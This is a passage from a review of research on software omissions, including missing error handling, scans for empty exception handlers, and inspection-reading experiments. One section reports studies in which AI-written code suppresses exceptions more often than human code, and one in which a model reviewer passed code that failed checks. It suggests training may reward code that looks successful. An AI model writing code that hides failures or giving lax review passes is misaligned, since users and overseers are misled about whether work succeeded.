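| 90 | 30 of 120 (25%) | 70 of 880 (8%) |
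| 270 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) |
| 450 | 30 of 480 (6%) | 70 of 520 (13%) |

Omissions are harder to catch than other defects in the first project, equally hard in the second, and easier in the third. Someone who saw only the 100 late defects couldn't tell the three projects apart.

Glass sampled only late defects, as did Duraes and colleagues. Fagan divided logic errors into missing and incorrect for those found in inspections, but not for the 8 errors per thousand statements found later. Perry and Stieg recorded the testing phase in which each fault was found, but broke those results down by where the fault originated, not by whether an omission caused it. The IBM database comparison that Chillarege and colleagues mention covers only the types of late faults. The share of omissions doesn't appear to increase between Fagan's early 25 to 50 percent and Glass's late 30 to 50 percent,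 but this is weak evidence because the programs differ, the methods are decades old and the ranges are wide.

In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared defects found before release with defects found after it. They collected bug fixes from open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, extracted the faulty and corrected versions of each function, and used the linked discussion to decide when each defect was found. For example, a report with steps to reproduce the problem suggested that the defect was found after release, and a mention of a failed automated test suggested that it was found before. Three researchers checked 400 of these decisions by hand and disagreed with only 12. The final comparison has 7,128 defects from each group, drawn from the same projects.

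None of the study's 44 metrics measures omission. They cover properties such as the code's size and complexity, how often people had changed it, and how many authors it had. The clearest difference was in the age of the functions. The study measures differences with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of one group has the higher value minus the chance that it has the lower one. For age, delta was 0.63 in C and C++, so the post-release defect was in the older function in about 81 percent of random pairs, ignoring ties. In Java, delta was 0.39. Part of this difference is expected, because a function has to be old enough to have been in a release before a user can find a defect in it.

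The closest thing to a measure of omission is how much the fix changed the function's line count. Repairs of omissions usually add lines, so if omissions persisted, late fixes should add more of them. The difference between early and late fixes was small in C and C++ (delta = 0.19) and negligible in Java. This is weak evidence at best that omissions persist, because line counts identify them poorly. Another metric, entropy, measures how unpredictable the code is to a statistical model trained on corrected functions. It didn't separate early defects from late ones, but it would be a poor detector of omissions anyway because it scores only the code that is there.

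Cotroneo and colleagues also excluded issues that developers had labelled as feature requests or enhancements. That is sensible for a study of bugs, but the complaint about open sessions could easily get such a label. The claim that omissions persist in the code is plausible but untested, and the study's published dataset could still be used to test it. Someone could take a sample of the faulty and corrected functions, label each defect as missing or wrong without knowing when it was found, and compare the two groups.

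### Why the shares cannot be averaged

| Record | Defects | When people found them | What counts as an omission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | About 169 errors in a COBOL program | Design and code inspections | Missing logic | More than 25%, at most about 50% |
| Perry and Stieg | Design and coding faults in one release; number confidential | Testing | Incomplete or omitted design or requirements, as a cause | 31% |
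| Glass, 1981 | 200 errors in two aircraft systems | In production | Omitted logic | 30%, or up to 50% with related categories |
| Glass, 2001 | No sample given | Not stated | Missing logic paths | 35% |
| Duraes and colleagues | 668 faults in 12 open-source programs | After release | Missing programming constructs | 64% |
| *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* | 588 requirements defects at Bosch | Over 4.5 years | Incomplete requirements | At most 61% |
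| Cotroneo and colleagues | 14,256 defects in open-source projects | Before and after release | Nothing | Not measured |

The percentages in the last column are shares of different things, so they shouldn't be averaged. Perry and Stieg counted causes. A developer who blamed an incomplete design may have repaired a wrong line of code, which Duraes and colleagues would have classified as "wrong". The Bosch study counted defects in a document, many of which may never have reached any code. Glass's 2001 figure may repeat his 1981 data, in which case an average would count the aircraft systems twice.

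Even the two studies that seem most alike have different denominators. Glass included errors in documentation and comments, while Duraes and colleagues looked only at code. Excluding the 27 documentation and comment errors and counting all the overlapping categories as omissions raises Glass's share of omissions from 30 percent to as much as 57 percent. Counting missing checks as "wrong" instead of as omissions lowers the share in Duraes and colleagues' open-source data from 64 to 47 percent. Differences in what the studies counted and how they classified it could therefore explain most of the apparent gap between them.

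The unit of counting also varies. Glass counted problem reports. In a separate analysis of 655 security patches, Duraes and colleagues counted each code change as a separate fix, so a vulnerability that needed two missing function calls counted twice. Giving larger studies more weight would not correct for these differences. Pooling Glass's 200 errors with the 668 open-source faults gives an omission share of 56 percent, and a plain average of the two shares gives 47 percent, but neither number is an estimate for any group of programs.

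## Failure analyses and code scans: missing error handling

Researchers can count omissions more reliably if they choose one kind and search for it systematically. They have studied missing error handling most. In this kind of omission, an operation can fail, but the program doesn't check for the failure, pass it to code that could handle it, or recover from it.

A failure analysis looks for missing error handling by working back from an outage to the code responsible. A code scan lists the places in the source code where a failure would go unhandled, even if no failure has ever happened there.

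### Three forms of the omission

Suppose the web shop saves each order in a database before it thanks the customer. (This example is invented too.) In some languages, such as C, a function usually reports failure through the value it returns. If `save` returns `False` when the database is down, this code ignores the failure:

```
def place_order(order):
    save(order)
    return ok("Thank you for your order.")
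```

In Java and Python, a function can instead raise an exception, which interrupts the program until an exception handler catches it. The handler can be empty:

```
def place_order(order):
    try:
        save(order)
    except DatabaseError:
        pass
    return ok("Thank you for your order.")
```

Or it can write a message to a log and continue:

```
def place_order(order):
    try:
        save(order)
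    except DatabaseError:
        log("Could not save the order.")
    return ok("Thank you for your order.")
```

All three versions thank the customer for an order the shop has no record of. A correct version would try again or show an error message.

The first version is hard for a reviewer to question because nothing in the line `save(order)` shows that it can fail. In the second, `pass` marks where the recovery should be. The third is easier to mistake for finished work because its handler has something in it. Deleting either handler would improve the code, because the exception would then stop the function before it thanked the customer.

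### Working back from outages

Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, studied 198 failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They chose the failures at random from the serious ones users had reported since 2010. Two researchers separately examined each failure's report, logs, code and patch before agreeing on a cause, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures.

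Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or their data. In 44 of these (92 percent), the software signalled an error that need not have been fatal, but other code then handled it incorrectly. The original problems ranged from hardware faults to wrong settings.

The 92 percent applies only to the catastrophic failures. Incorrect error handling played a part in 25 percent of the others, and about 41 percent of the whole sample. Some of this difference is expected, because developers build these systems to survive the loss of a component, so a fault usually has to get past the error handling before it can take down the whole system. HBase also supplied 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, so its developers' habits strongly affect the result.

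Yuan and colleagues divide the faulty error handling as follows:

| Fault | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| The handler ignores the error or only logs it | 25% |
| The handler catches too many kinds of error and shuts the system down | 8% |
| The handler contains a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment | 2% |
| The fault is specific to the system, but any test that ran the faulty code would expose it | 23% |
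| The fault is complex, and the developers had not foreseen the situation | 34% |

A reviewer could find the faults in the first three rows, 35 percent in total, without knowing the system. Simple tests of the error handling could have caught those faults and the ones in the fourth row, which together make up 58 percent.

Some of these faults are omissions, most clearly the ignored errors and unfinished handlers, which make up 27 percent. In one HBase failure, an exception interrupted the program while it was splitting a large table region in two, after it had removed the old region's record. The handler only logged "split failed", so users lost the data. The developers fixed this by adding a retry. Some of the complex faults are omissions too, so 27 percent is a minimum. In one of these, a client machine with faulty memory reported to HDFS that one good copy of the data after another was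 corrupt, and HDFS treated the data as lost because it had no step to verify such reports.

In every case but one, the developers had checked for the error, but their code did not respond to it usefully. Yuan and colleagues attribute this partly to the Java compiler, which forces programmers to catch many exceptions but accepts an empty handler. They found five empty handlers in their own software, written only to make the code compile.

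"Incorrect error handling" might cover almost any bug, because a program can reach most of its code from some error handler. Yuan and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that many of the faults are visible in the handler itself. Their argument is convincing for the 35 percent, but less convincing for the complex faults.

A failure analysis also can't show how dangerous the average empty handler is. Errors that the software handled correctly don't produce failure reports, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge, and neither do empty handlers that no error has reached.

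### Scanning for empty handlers

To see how common the simple faults were, Yuan and colleagues wrote a checker called Aspirator. For each instruction that can raise an exception, it finds the handler and warns if the handler is empty, only writes to the log, or contains "TODO" or "FIXME". It also warns about handlers that catch a broad class of exceptions and shut the program down. It doesn't warn about an empty handler if the code just after it tests a variable that the failed operation should have set, because that test can handle the error instead.

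Aspirator would have found the faults behind 33 percent of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems. This is a weak test, since its rules came from those failures. The researchers then ran it on the latest versions of nine systems, most of which already used other bug-finding tools. It found 121 bugs, 101 of which were ignored errors. It also found 379 "bad practices", whose consequences the researchers couldn't determine, and gave 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 of the bugs and bad practices to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 and rejected 17.

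The 500 bugs and bad practices come to about 1.4 percent of the 36,745 handlers in the nine systems. Hollow handlers were therefore fairly rare in this code, though some could bring down a whole cluster of machines.

Developers disagreed about how much this mattered. One wrote, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". That is sometimes fair. For example, failing to delete a temporary file may do no harm. But a programmer's belief that an exception can't happen is poor evidence that it can't. One empty handler in HBase had the comment "Will never happen", yet a number growing too large for its variable could have raised the exception, and ignoring it could have lost data.

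### Dropped error codes in Linux

Java programs can hardly avoid having handlers, but C has no exceptions, so a programmer can ignore a failure by writing nothing. In *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues measured how often this happened in Linux 2.6. Their tool traced 34 common error codes through all the file systems and three major storage drivers. It found 9,022 calls to functions that could return one of these codes, and in 1,153 of them (13 percent) the caller did not save the code.

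In one example, a function in Apple's HFS file system reserves memory for a search and returns an error code if no memory is left. Eleven of its 14 callers discarded the error code. At least one of those 11 then used the memory as if it had been reserved, which could crash the computer or corrupt data.

Callers dropped 19.6 percent of the error codes from writing and related operations, compared with 4.3 percent of those from read operations. All the dropped read codes came from reading ahead, where a failure matters little because the system can read the data again later. Some functions signal the same failure in two ways, so a caller can safely ignore one of them. Gunawi and colleagues therefore looked separately at three write-related functions that they knew had only one signal. Callers dropped 67 of the 97 codes from these functions.

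In the file systems, callers dropped a larger share of error codes from functions defined farther away. They dropped 6 percent of the codes from functions in the same file, 13 percent from other files in the same module, and 16 percent from other modules. Programmers are probably less familiar with how distant functions can fail. A reviewer reading a diff has the same problem, because the diff may show only the call.

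A dropped error code does not always cause harm. The researchers removed 39 false alarms by hand and confirmed some of the remaining cases by simulating disk failures. In one test, a file server failed to write a client's data to disk and did not report the failure to the client. But the researchers tested only a few cases this way, so the 13 percent measures how often code ignores failures, not how often users lose data.

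The count leaves out other omissions. The tool couldn't trace about a fifth of the calls made through function pointers, or errors that arrive after the original call ends. It also accepted any IF statement that included the error code, even one that did nothing about the error. Nearly all the faulty handlers behind the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied would have passed under that rule, since their developers had checked for the error. The 13 percent and the 92 percent therefore measure largely different omissions.

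Many of the dropped error codes were probably ignored deliberately. A comment in the ext3 file system reads, "Error, skip block and hope for the best." One in ReiserFS reads, "We can't do anything about an error here." Gunawi and colleagues suspect that the design is often at fault, because a file system that can't recover from a failed write has little use for the error code. In Marick's terms, that is a design omission, and a reviewer who asks only for an IF statement will get another check that doesn't handle the error.

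### Inferring a missing check from other callers

Gunawi and colleagues assumed that callers should always check an error code. For many other functions, nobody has written down whether a check is necessary. *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (Engler, Chen and colleagues, 2001) showed how to infer the rule from the code. If most callers check a function's result, the programmers who wrote them presumably believed the function could fail, so the callers that don't check may be missing a necessary check.

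Suppose the web shop's code calls `save` in 100 places. The method has four steps:

1. Assume that every function can fail, including `save`.
2. Look at each call and record whether the code checks the result before using it. Here, 95 calls have a check and 5 don't.
3. Give each function a score that is high if nearly all of its callers check the result and there are many of them.
4. Sort the unchecked calls by their function's score. A person reads down the list and stops when there are too many false alarms.

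With *n* calls, of which *c* have a check, the score is:

z = (c/n − 0.9) ÷ √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ n)

The 0.9 is the share of checked calls that Engler and colleagues typically use as their baseline. The score, z, is how many standard errors the actual share lies above or below that baseline. For `save`, z is (0.95 − 0.9) ÷ 0.03, or about 1.7. The same proportion is stronger evidence in a larger sample, so z would be 5.3 if 950 of 1,000 callers had a check, but only 0.7 if 19 of 20 did.

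The five unchecked calls to `save` are not necessarily bugs. One might store a page-view count that nobody would miss. The score is used only to choose which calls a person should look at first.

Engler and colleagues applied the method to functions that return a null pointer, an address that points to nothing, when they fail. They found 195 bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, with 37 false positives. Of these bugs, 116 involved functions the researchers hadn't known could fail this way, so a scan using a hand-written list of such functions would have missed them. The 195 can't be used to estimate how many checks were missing, because the researchers stopped reading each list when it became too noisy.

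The comparison also exposed a check that was present but wrong. When the Linux function `seg_alloc` failed, it returned an error number encoded as a non-null pointer, which callers had to detect with a special test. One caller tested for a null pointer instead, so it would have treated every failure as a success and written to an invalid address. The researchers had not been looking for this kind of mistake and noticed it only when the checker wrongly flagged another caller that used the right test.

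The same reasoning applies to any step that should follow another. Engler and colleagues looked for pairs of functions that programmers usually call together, such as one that takes a lock and one that releases it, and found 23 errors in Linux where the second call was missing. This method could also reveal the missing sign-out in the password example. If the shop's code ended all open sessions after nearly every other password change, the reset function would stand out, even though no document mentions the rule.

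### When other callers are a poor guide

The inference fails if everyone omits the check. Gunawi and colleagues' counts make it possible to see what would happen to three real Linux functions. The scores below apply Engler and colleagues' formula to those counts and treat a saved error code as a checked one:

| Function | Calls | Checked | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ide_setup_pci_device` | 33 | 32 | 1.3 |
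| `find_init`, the HFS memory function | 14 | 3 | −8.6 |
| `unregister_filesystem` | 54 | 1 | −21.6 |

The one unchecked call to `ide_setup_pci_device` would be near the top of the list. The 11 unchecked calls to `find_init` would be far down, even though they can crash the computer. But a low score can also be correct. Gunawi and colleagues think it may be safe to ignore the result of `unregister_filesystem`, since 53 of 54 callers do. The ratio alone doesn't show whether callers are making the same mistake or the check is unnecessary.

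This is a serious limit for error codes. About 871 of the 1,153 dropped codes came from functions whose codes more than half of callers dropped. The inference works best when more than four in five callers save the code, and only about 80 of the dropped codes came from such functions.

Comparing callers also works less well on new code. A function that arrives in the same pull request as its only caller has no other callers to compare. Many similar new calls can also make existing suspects harder to find. If a coding agent added 20 calls to `save` and checked none of them, the share of checked calls would fall from 95 to 79 percent and z from 1.7 to −4.0. The five original suspects would then move down the list along with the new ones.

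Finally, the method shows only that a check exists. If 95 callers test the result of `save` and then merely log the failure, the inference counts all 95 as good examples.

### Error handling in model-written code

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of how often language models and people leave out error handling. Parris wrote a scanner for code that hides its own failures and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. One check, for handlers that suppress exceptions, produced 263 findings in the AI files, 42 percent more than the 185 in the human-written files.

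Parris suggests that training is responsible, because people who rate a model's code may penalise a crash more than a wrong result that looks like success. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Comparing models with and without such training, as Parris proposes, would test it.

The 42 percent figure is also uncertain. Parris designed the checks after noticing the pattern in AI-assisted projects, and not every suppressed exception is a defect. The AI and human files were not matched by type of program. More importantly, the figure compares findings per file, not per handler. If models write more handlers than people do, they could produce more that suppress exceptions even if each handler is no more likely to do so. However, the AI files did not have more findings of every kind. The scanner found 96 unsupervised background tasks in the human files and 80 in the AI files.

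In a smaller test, Parris had a language model apply the same checks to three files. On two of them, the model gave a pass on all 15 checks that the scanner had marked as failed, and on the third it gave a pass on two of seven. This may mean that a model reviewer overlooks hollow handlers, but the test used only one model, and the scanner could have been wrong.

*A Preliminary Study on the Robustness of Code Generation* (2025) also compared code from language models with human-written reference code, and judged an average of 43.1 percent of the model code to be less robust. Recurring patterns included missing error handling and missing checks on values and ranges. The gap was larger for control expressions, such as the conditions in IF statements, than for exception handling. The models are long out of date, so the percentage is mainly of historical interest.

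Assunção (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, found that model-written code had fewer bugs overall than human-written code, and that its bugs took less effort to fix. This doesn't contradict Parris, because code can have fewer bugs and still suppress more exceptions. Together, the comparisons give weak evidence that models write more hollow handlers than people do, and little idea of how large the difference is in current models.

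Two larger studies from 2026 have no human baseline. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira and Vieira (2026) analysed 86,726 pieces of code from seven models and report that the code often lacks basic input validation or memory-safety checks. They chose only code that had failed to compile or run, so the study doesn't measure how often working code lacks these checks.

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, measured whether tests run the error handling that coding agents do write. In merged pull requests, tests missed 81 percent of the added lines classed as try-catch code in Python and 86 percent in Java, though the Java figure is based on only 43 lines. The Python figure is less striking because tests also missed 63 percent of ordinary assignments. In Java they missed only 16 percent of assignments, so the gap between try-catch code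 and assignments was much wider.

It would be worth running the error handlers that tests haven't reached. In Yuan and colleagues' sample, 23 percent of the catastrophic failures came from error handling that would have failed the first time a test reached it. A passing test doesn't prove that a handler is adequate, though, since an empty one can pass.

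## Experiments on reading for one class of defect

The code scans found omissions by searching for one narrow kind at a time, and human reviewers can specialise in the same way. In defect-based reading, each member of a team follows a written procedure for finding one class of defect and relies on the others to find the rest. Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili tested this method on requirements specifications in 1993, and reported in 1995 that teams using it found more defects than other teams. Later experiments have given conflicting results about the benefit, and the evidence on omissions comes from a handful of defects.

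### Active design reviews

The idea goes back to *Active Design Reviews* (Parnas and Weiss, 1985). Parnas and Weiss worked on an experimental redevelopment of the flight software for the US Navy's A-7E aircraft, and they thought conventional design reviews were shallow. Reviewers received more documentation than they could read, nobody was responsible for any particular part, and a reviewer who felt unsure could stay silent.

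Parnas and Weiss replaced the large review meeting with several small reviews, each with one purpose and a reviewer suited to it. For the part of the software that dealt with hardware devices, one reviewer checked whether the designers' assumptions would still hold if the Navy replaced a device. Another checked whether the functions provided were enough for the programs that would use them.

Reviewers also had to fill in a questionnaire, with questions such as "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" To answer, a reviewer has to find the assumptions, and a reviewer who can't find them may have discovered an omission. If the question were only whether such assumptions exist, a reviewer could answer "yes" without reading anything.

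This only works if the designers write their assumptions down separately from the functions, so that the same information appears twice. Parnas and Weiss recommend this redundancy because it makes missing items detectable. One of their functions reports whether the system is in a given mode, and their list of assumptions includes one that mode changes are instantaneous. If the designers had left out that assumption, a reviewer comparing the list with the function should ask what the function returns during a change. The list partly serves as a higher-level document, although it can't help with anything the designers forgot in both places.

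Parnas and Weiss had programmers who knew avionics, but not necessarily the particular devices, compare the assumptions with the functions, and thought this ignorance might even help. They don't explain why, but presumably an expert fills a gap from memory without noticing it. A stranger may be better at noticing that a document is incomplete by its own standards, but only someone who knows the users can notice that it never mentions something they need. Their view is therefore compatible with that of the lead engineer who blamed missed business-logic faults on a lack of project background.

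Parnas and Weiss say that their method found many more errors than a conventional review would have, but they give no counts.

### Three sets of instructions

Porter, Votta and Basili turned the idea into an experiment by comparing readers with three kinds of instructions. Porter and Votta, who later repeated the experiment with professionals, describe the instructions as follows:

| Method | What the reader receives | What the reader looks for |
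|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | A list of defect classes, such as "missing functionality" | Every class |
| Checklist | The same list, plus questions such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" | Most of the same defects |
| Scenario | The same list, plus a step-by-step procedure | One narrow group of the checklist's defects |

Even the ad hoc readers therefore knew to look for missing content. The checklist added questions from several industrial checklists, but no method for answering them. A reader checking whether all interfaces are clearly defined still has to work out which interfaces there should be.

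The three scenarios gave reviewers a method for finding defects. One was for inconsistent data types, one for incorrect functionality, and one for ambiguities or missing functionality, so each member of a three-person team could have a different one. The scenarios were more detailed than the checklist, but together they addressed only about half of the faults it covered.

### Looking for missing functionality step by step

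The scenario for ambiguities or missing functionality has three steps:

1. For each functional requirement, identify the precision, response time and similar limits it needs. Check that the specification states them all.
2. For each functional requirement, identify the events that the system monitors. Look for a sequence of events that allows more than one output value, and for a sequence that gives no output value.
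3. For each mode of the system, identify the monitored events. Look for a sequence that allows the system to move into two or more modes.

Suppose a controller keeps the water in a tank between two levels by switching a pump on and off. (This example is invented, and much simpler than the specifications in the experiment.) Its specification has two requirements:

| Event | Pump |
|---|---|
| The level falls below 20 cm | On |
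| The level rises above 80 cm | Off |

Both lines are correct, and a reader who checks them one at a time will approve them. A reader following the scenario starts by looking for a response time and finds an omission, because the specification has no requirement for how quickly the pump must react.

In the second step, the reader lists the two events and tries out sequences. No sequence gives two outputs, because the level can't cross both limits at once. To find a sequence with no output, the reader can start with the shortest one, in which the controller has just been switched on and neither event has happened yet:

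| What happens | Pump |
|---|---|
| Power on at 50 cm, then the level falls to 15 cm | On, after the fall |
| Power on at 50 cm, and the level stays there | Not specified |
| Power on at 10 cm, and the level stays there | Not specified |

The last row is the dangerous one because the water is already below 20 cm. It can't *fall* below 20 cm, so nothing in the specification turns the pump on, and the tank could stay nearly empty even though the controller meets its specification. The specification is missing a rule for what the pump should do at start-up. The third step adds nothing here because the specification doesn't divide the controller's operation into modes.

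The reader found this gap by patiently trying sequences, without needing to know anything about pumps. But the method works only for events that the reader thinks to include. If the level sensor sticks at 50 cm, the controller receives no event and the tank can run dry. Someone who lists only the events in the specification won't find that omission, just as a complete decision table can't reveal an input that nobody thought of.

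The procedure also suits some documents better than others. Basili, Shull and Lanubile explain in *Building Knowledge through Families of Experiments* that defect-based reading was meant for requirements in SCR, a notation that describes a system as a state machine, which moves between modes as events occur. A reader can take events and modes straight from SCR's tables, but would first have to extract them from ordinary prose and might overlook some. Perspective-based reading, in which each reviewer takes the role of one user of the document, was designed for natural language.

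### The experiment with students

The readers were 48 graduate students on a formal methods course, split into two runs of 24. More than half had at least two years of industrial experience. They attended two 75-minute lectures and practised on a specification for a lift controller, then worked in 16 teams of three.

Each team inspected two specifications. The first had 24 pages and 42 known faults, and described a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator. The second had 31 pages and 26 known faults, and described a car's cruise control. Team members read alone for up to two hours and wrote down every fault they noticed. They then met for up to two hours to compile a team list.

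The experimenters assigned each team a method at random, except that teams that used scenarios in the first round had to use them again in the second. Otherwise, their members might have kept using the scenario procedures during ad hoc or checklist reading without anyone being able to tell.

The mean share of known faults on the teams' final lists was:

| Specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
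|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |

On the water-level specification, a typical scenario team found about 24 of the 42 faults, compared with 18 for an ad hoc team and 17 for a checklist team. The differences between methods were significant at the 0.01 level, so differences this large would arise less than 1 percent of the time if the methods were equally good. Checklist and ad hoc teams didn't differ significantly from each other. The ranges overlapped, since the weakest scenario team on the water-level specification found 40 percent of the faults and the two best ad hoc teams found 50 percent.

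The restriction on switching methods slightly weakens the comparison. Three teams used scenarios in both rounds, so they supplied six of the 11 scenario inspections. Porter and Votta acknowledge that they can't rule out that these teams were better to begin with. Eight of the 11 inspections also took place in the second round, when everyone had more practice, but practice is an unlikely explanation because detection rates did not differ significantly between rounds (p = 0.54).

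A harder problem is that scenario readers had two advantages, a procedure and a narrower job. The experiment can't separate their effects because no group received a narrow job without a procedure. Perhaps telling one ad hoc reader to look only for missing functionality would have worked nearly as well, and it would have taken much less work than writing a scenario.

Porter and Votta report in *What Makes Inspections Work?* that readers using scenarios were better at finding the defects their scenarios targeted and no worse at finding others. Looking for one class of defect, such as missing functionality, did not seem to make readers more likely to overlook another, such as wrong data types.

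### Six faults

These totals are weak evidence about omissions because they combine all kinds of fault. Two of the three scenarios mainly targeted errors of commission. The third, for ambiguities or missing functionality, covered only six of the 68 known faults, five in one specification and one in the other.

Readers with that scenario found a median of two of the five faults, compared with one for ad hoc readers and none for checklist readers. This result favors the scenario, but the evidence is weak. Each scenario team had one reader for this class, so only five or six people used the scenario on that specification, and the median would have changed if a few of them had each found one more fault. Some of the five faults may also have been ambiguities rather than omissions, since the scenario covers both.

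The typical reader missed three of the five faults, even though these readers had up to two hours, a notation that lays out events in tables, and a procedure designed for exactly this class of fault.

The scenario also covers only some omissions. Its first step can reveal missing performance requirements, but none of its steps deal with the hardware, software and people that the system will run with. The scenario for data types may also have exposed a few omissions. The reader checks that each object mentioned in the specification's overview also appears in the section on external interfaces, and an object missing from that section is an omission. Parnas and Weiss had recommended comparing redundant lists in this way.

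### Professional developers

Students may read differently from people who inspect specifications for a living, so Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The materials and time limits were the same, although the professionals scheduled their own sessions. Again the method made a significant difference (p < 0.01):

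| Specification | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Each cell is the average of only two teams. On the cruise-control specification, one scenario team found 27 percent of the faults, the same as each ad hoc team, so the scenario teams' higher average there comes entirely from the other team.

The professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method and on both specifications. Porter and Votta emphasise that nearly all the statistical tests had the same outcome in both groups, and conclude that students were an adequate model of professionals. This conclusion is fair for the ranking of scenarios over the other methods, but a manager who relied on the students' figures would have greatly overestimated how many faults professionals would find. One plausible reason for the gap is that the students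 were taking a course in formal methods, while the formal notation in these specifications was not standard in industry.

The replication did not break its results down by class of fault, so it adds nothing to the evidence on omissions.

### Checklists

Checklists did worst in all four comparisons in the two experiments. Ad hoc reading was significantly better than checklist reading among the professionals, but the difference among the students could have been chance. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, by Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio, describes an independent replication at the University of Bari that compared all three methods. Checklist readers had no significant advantage over ad hoc readers there either.

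This result is awkward because checklists were the industry standard at the time. Porter and Votta attribute it to the questions being too general. Another possible explanation is that answering questions on many topics uses up a two-hour reading without leading the reader to any particular fault.

However, this result doesn't show that checklists are ineffective in general. The ad hoc readers already had a list of defect classes, so the experiments measured only what the questions added to that list. The questions also came from general industrial checklists, and none of the experiments tested a list based on a project's own history, like the ranking of recent errors that Fagan's inspectors used.

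### Replications that found no benefit

Other researchers could repeat the experiment fairly easily because the original team shared its materials. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, summarise the results:

| Experiment | Readers | Compared with | Did defect-based reading find more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland (the original) | 48 students | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
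| Lucent | 18 professionals | Ad hoc and checklist | Yes |
| Bari | 30 students | Ad hoc and checklist | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 students | Checklist | Only on the cruise-control specification |
| Linköping | 24 students | Checklist | No |

Porter and Votta took part in both experiments that showed a clear benefit from scenario reading. Those two experiments had 66 readers. The three outside replications had 104, and the benefit appeared on only one specification in one of them. At Bari, scenario readers were not significantly better even at finding the defects their scenarios targeted, which is the most direct test of the idea.

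"No" in the table means that the difference was not statistically significant. An experiment with a few dozen readers of varying ability can easily miss a moderate benefit, so the replications don't rule one out. But chance may not fully explain the differing results. Regnell and colleagues describe a 1999 meta-analysis in which Hayes combined the five experiments and found that the size of the effect was not consistent across them.

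Hayes's analysis suggests two reasons why the American experiments had different results. Their readers were more familiar with the notation, and cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. Neither explanation can be tested with the available data, but the first seems more likely. A procedure that starts by listing every monitored event is little use to someone who is still learning to read the tables, and Fusaro and colleagues say that differences in culture and skills made the materials difficult to apply at Bari. The second explanation doesn't fit the Strathclyde result well, because the European readers there benefited only on the cruise-control specification.

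Defect-based reading probably helps people who already know the notation well, but these experiments don't show by how much. The replications added readers but little evidence about omissions, because they used the same two specifications. Readers using the scenario for missing functionality therefore had the same six faults to find, except perhaps at Linköping, where the researchers added more defects to the list.

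### What meetings added

The experiments agree much more closely about meetings. Every reader handed in a list of faults before the team met, so the researchers could compare these lists with the team's. A meeting gain was a fault that appeared only on the team's list, and a meeting loss was one that a reader had found alone but that was missing from the team's list.

| Readers | Gains | Losses | Net change |
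|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.9% | 7.2% | −3.3% |
| Professionals | 5.0% | 6.7% | −1.7% |

The percentages are shares of all known faults. In a typical student meeting about the water-level specification, the team discovered about two new faults and lost about three. Porter and Votta found that the net changes were not significantly different from zero. The replications at Bari and Strathclyde had the same result.

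Faults can be lost in a meeting because the others persuade the finder that nothing is wrong, or because the finder can't reconstruct the problem. Porter and Votta suspect that losses are larger in practice, where a week or two may pass between reading and meeting, than in the experiment, where the gap was a day or two.

These were not quite Fagan's meetings, in which the team does most of its searching together. A later experiment with 21 graduate students and 27 professionals tested that arrangement as well. Porter and Johnson report it in *Assessing Software Review Meetings*, and Porter and Votta summarise its three conditions:

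- Reviewers prepare alone, then look for faults together, as Fagan recommended.
- Reviewers look for faults alone, then meet to collect them and find more.
- Reviewers look for faults alone, then look again, still alone.

The third group found the most faults. It did no better than the second group in the first phase, but a second solitary reading turned up more new faults than a meeting did. The two kinds of meeting did not differ significantly, and there was no sign that meetings were especially good at revealing particular faults.

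That last result counts against the idea that paraphrasing a document aloud helps a team notice omissions. In the specification experiments, a reader also paraphrased each requirement to the team, and the gains were only 4 to 5 percent. Paraphrasing may well reveal omissions to someone who hasn't studied the document, but it seems to add little after three people have each searched it for two hours.

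Meetings also help by removing false positives. This could matter more for omissions than for other defects. Anyone can confirm that two sentences contradict each other, but a report that the specification lacks a start-up rule is correct only if the system needs one. The specification's author is often the best person to judge that, and normally attends such meetings in industry but was absent from the ones in these experiments.

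## Experiments on reading from a user's, designer's or tester's perspective

Defect-based reading has each reviewer look for one class of defect, while in perspective-based reading (PBR) each reviewer takes the role of someone who will later use the document and builds what that person would build from it. If content is missing, the reviewer should find that something can't be built. In experiments, PBR has usually done better than reading without a procedure, but results against checklists are mixed. Most researchers counted omissions together with other defects. The few who counted them separately found weak evidence that PBR helps more with omissions than with other defects.

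### How PBR works

Basili, Green and colleagues (1996), in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, describe three perspectives for reading a requirements specification in ordinary prose:

| Perspective | What the reader builds |
|---|---|
| Tester | A set of tests for each requirement |
| Designer | A high-level design of the system |
| User | A user's manual |

In some later experiments, the reader taking the user's perspective wrote use cases, which describe step by step how someone would use the system, instead of a manual. Readers also answer a short list of questions as they work. Each reader examines the document from only one perspective, so the team relies on the three perspectives together to cover it.

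The product the reader creates helps them find omissions by giving them something to compare the specification with. A test, for example, needs a starting situation, an action and an expected result, so a reader who has to write one knows what information the specification should supply. If the specification omits the expected result, the reader is left with a blank, which works much like the placeholders that helped language models notice deleted lines in *AbsenceBench*.

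### A tester reads a cash-machine requirement

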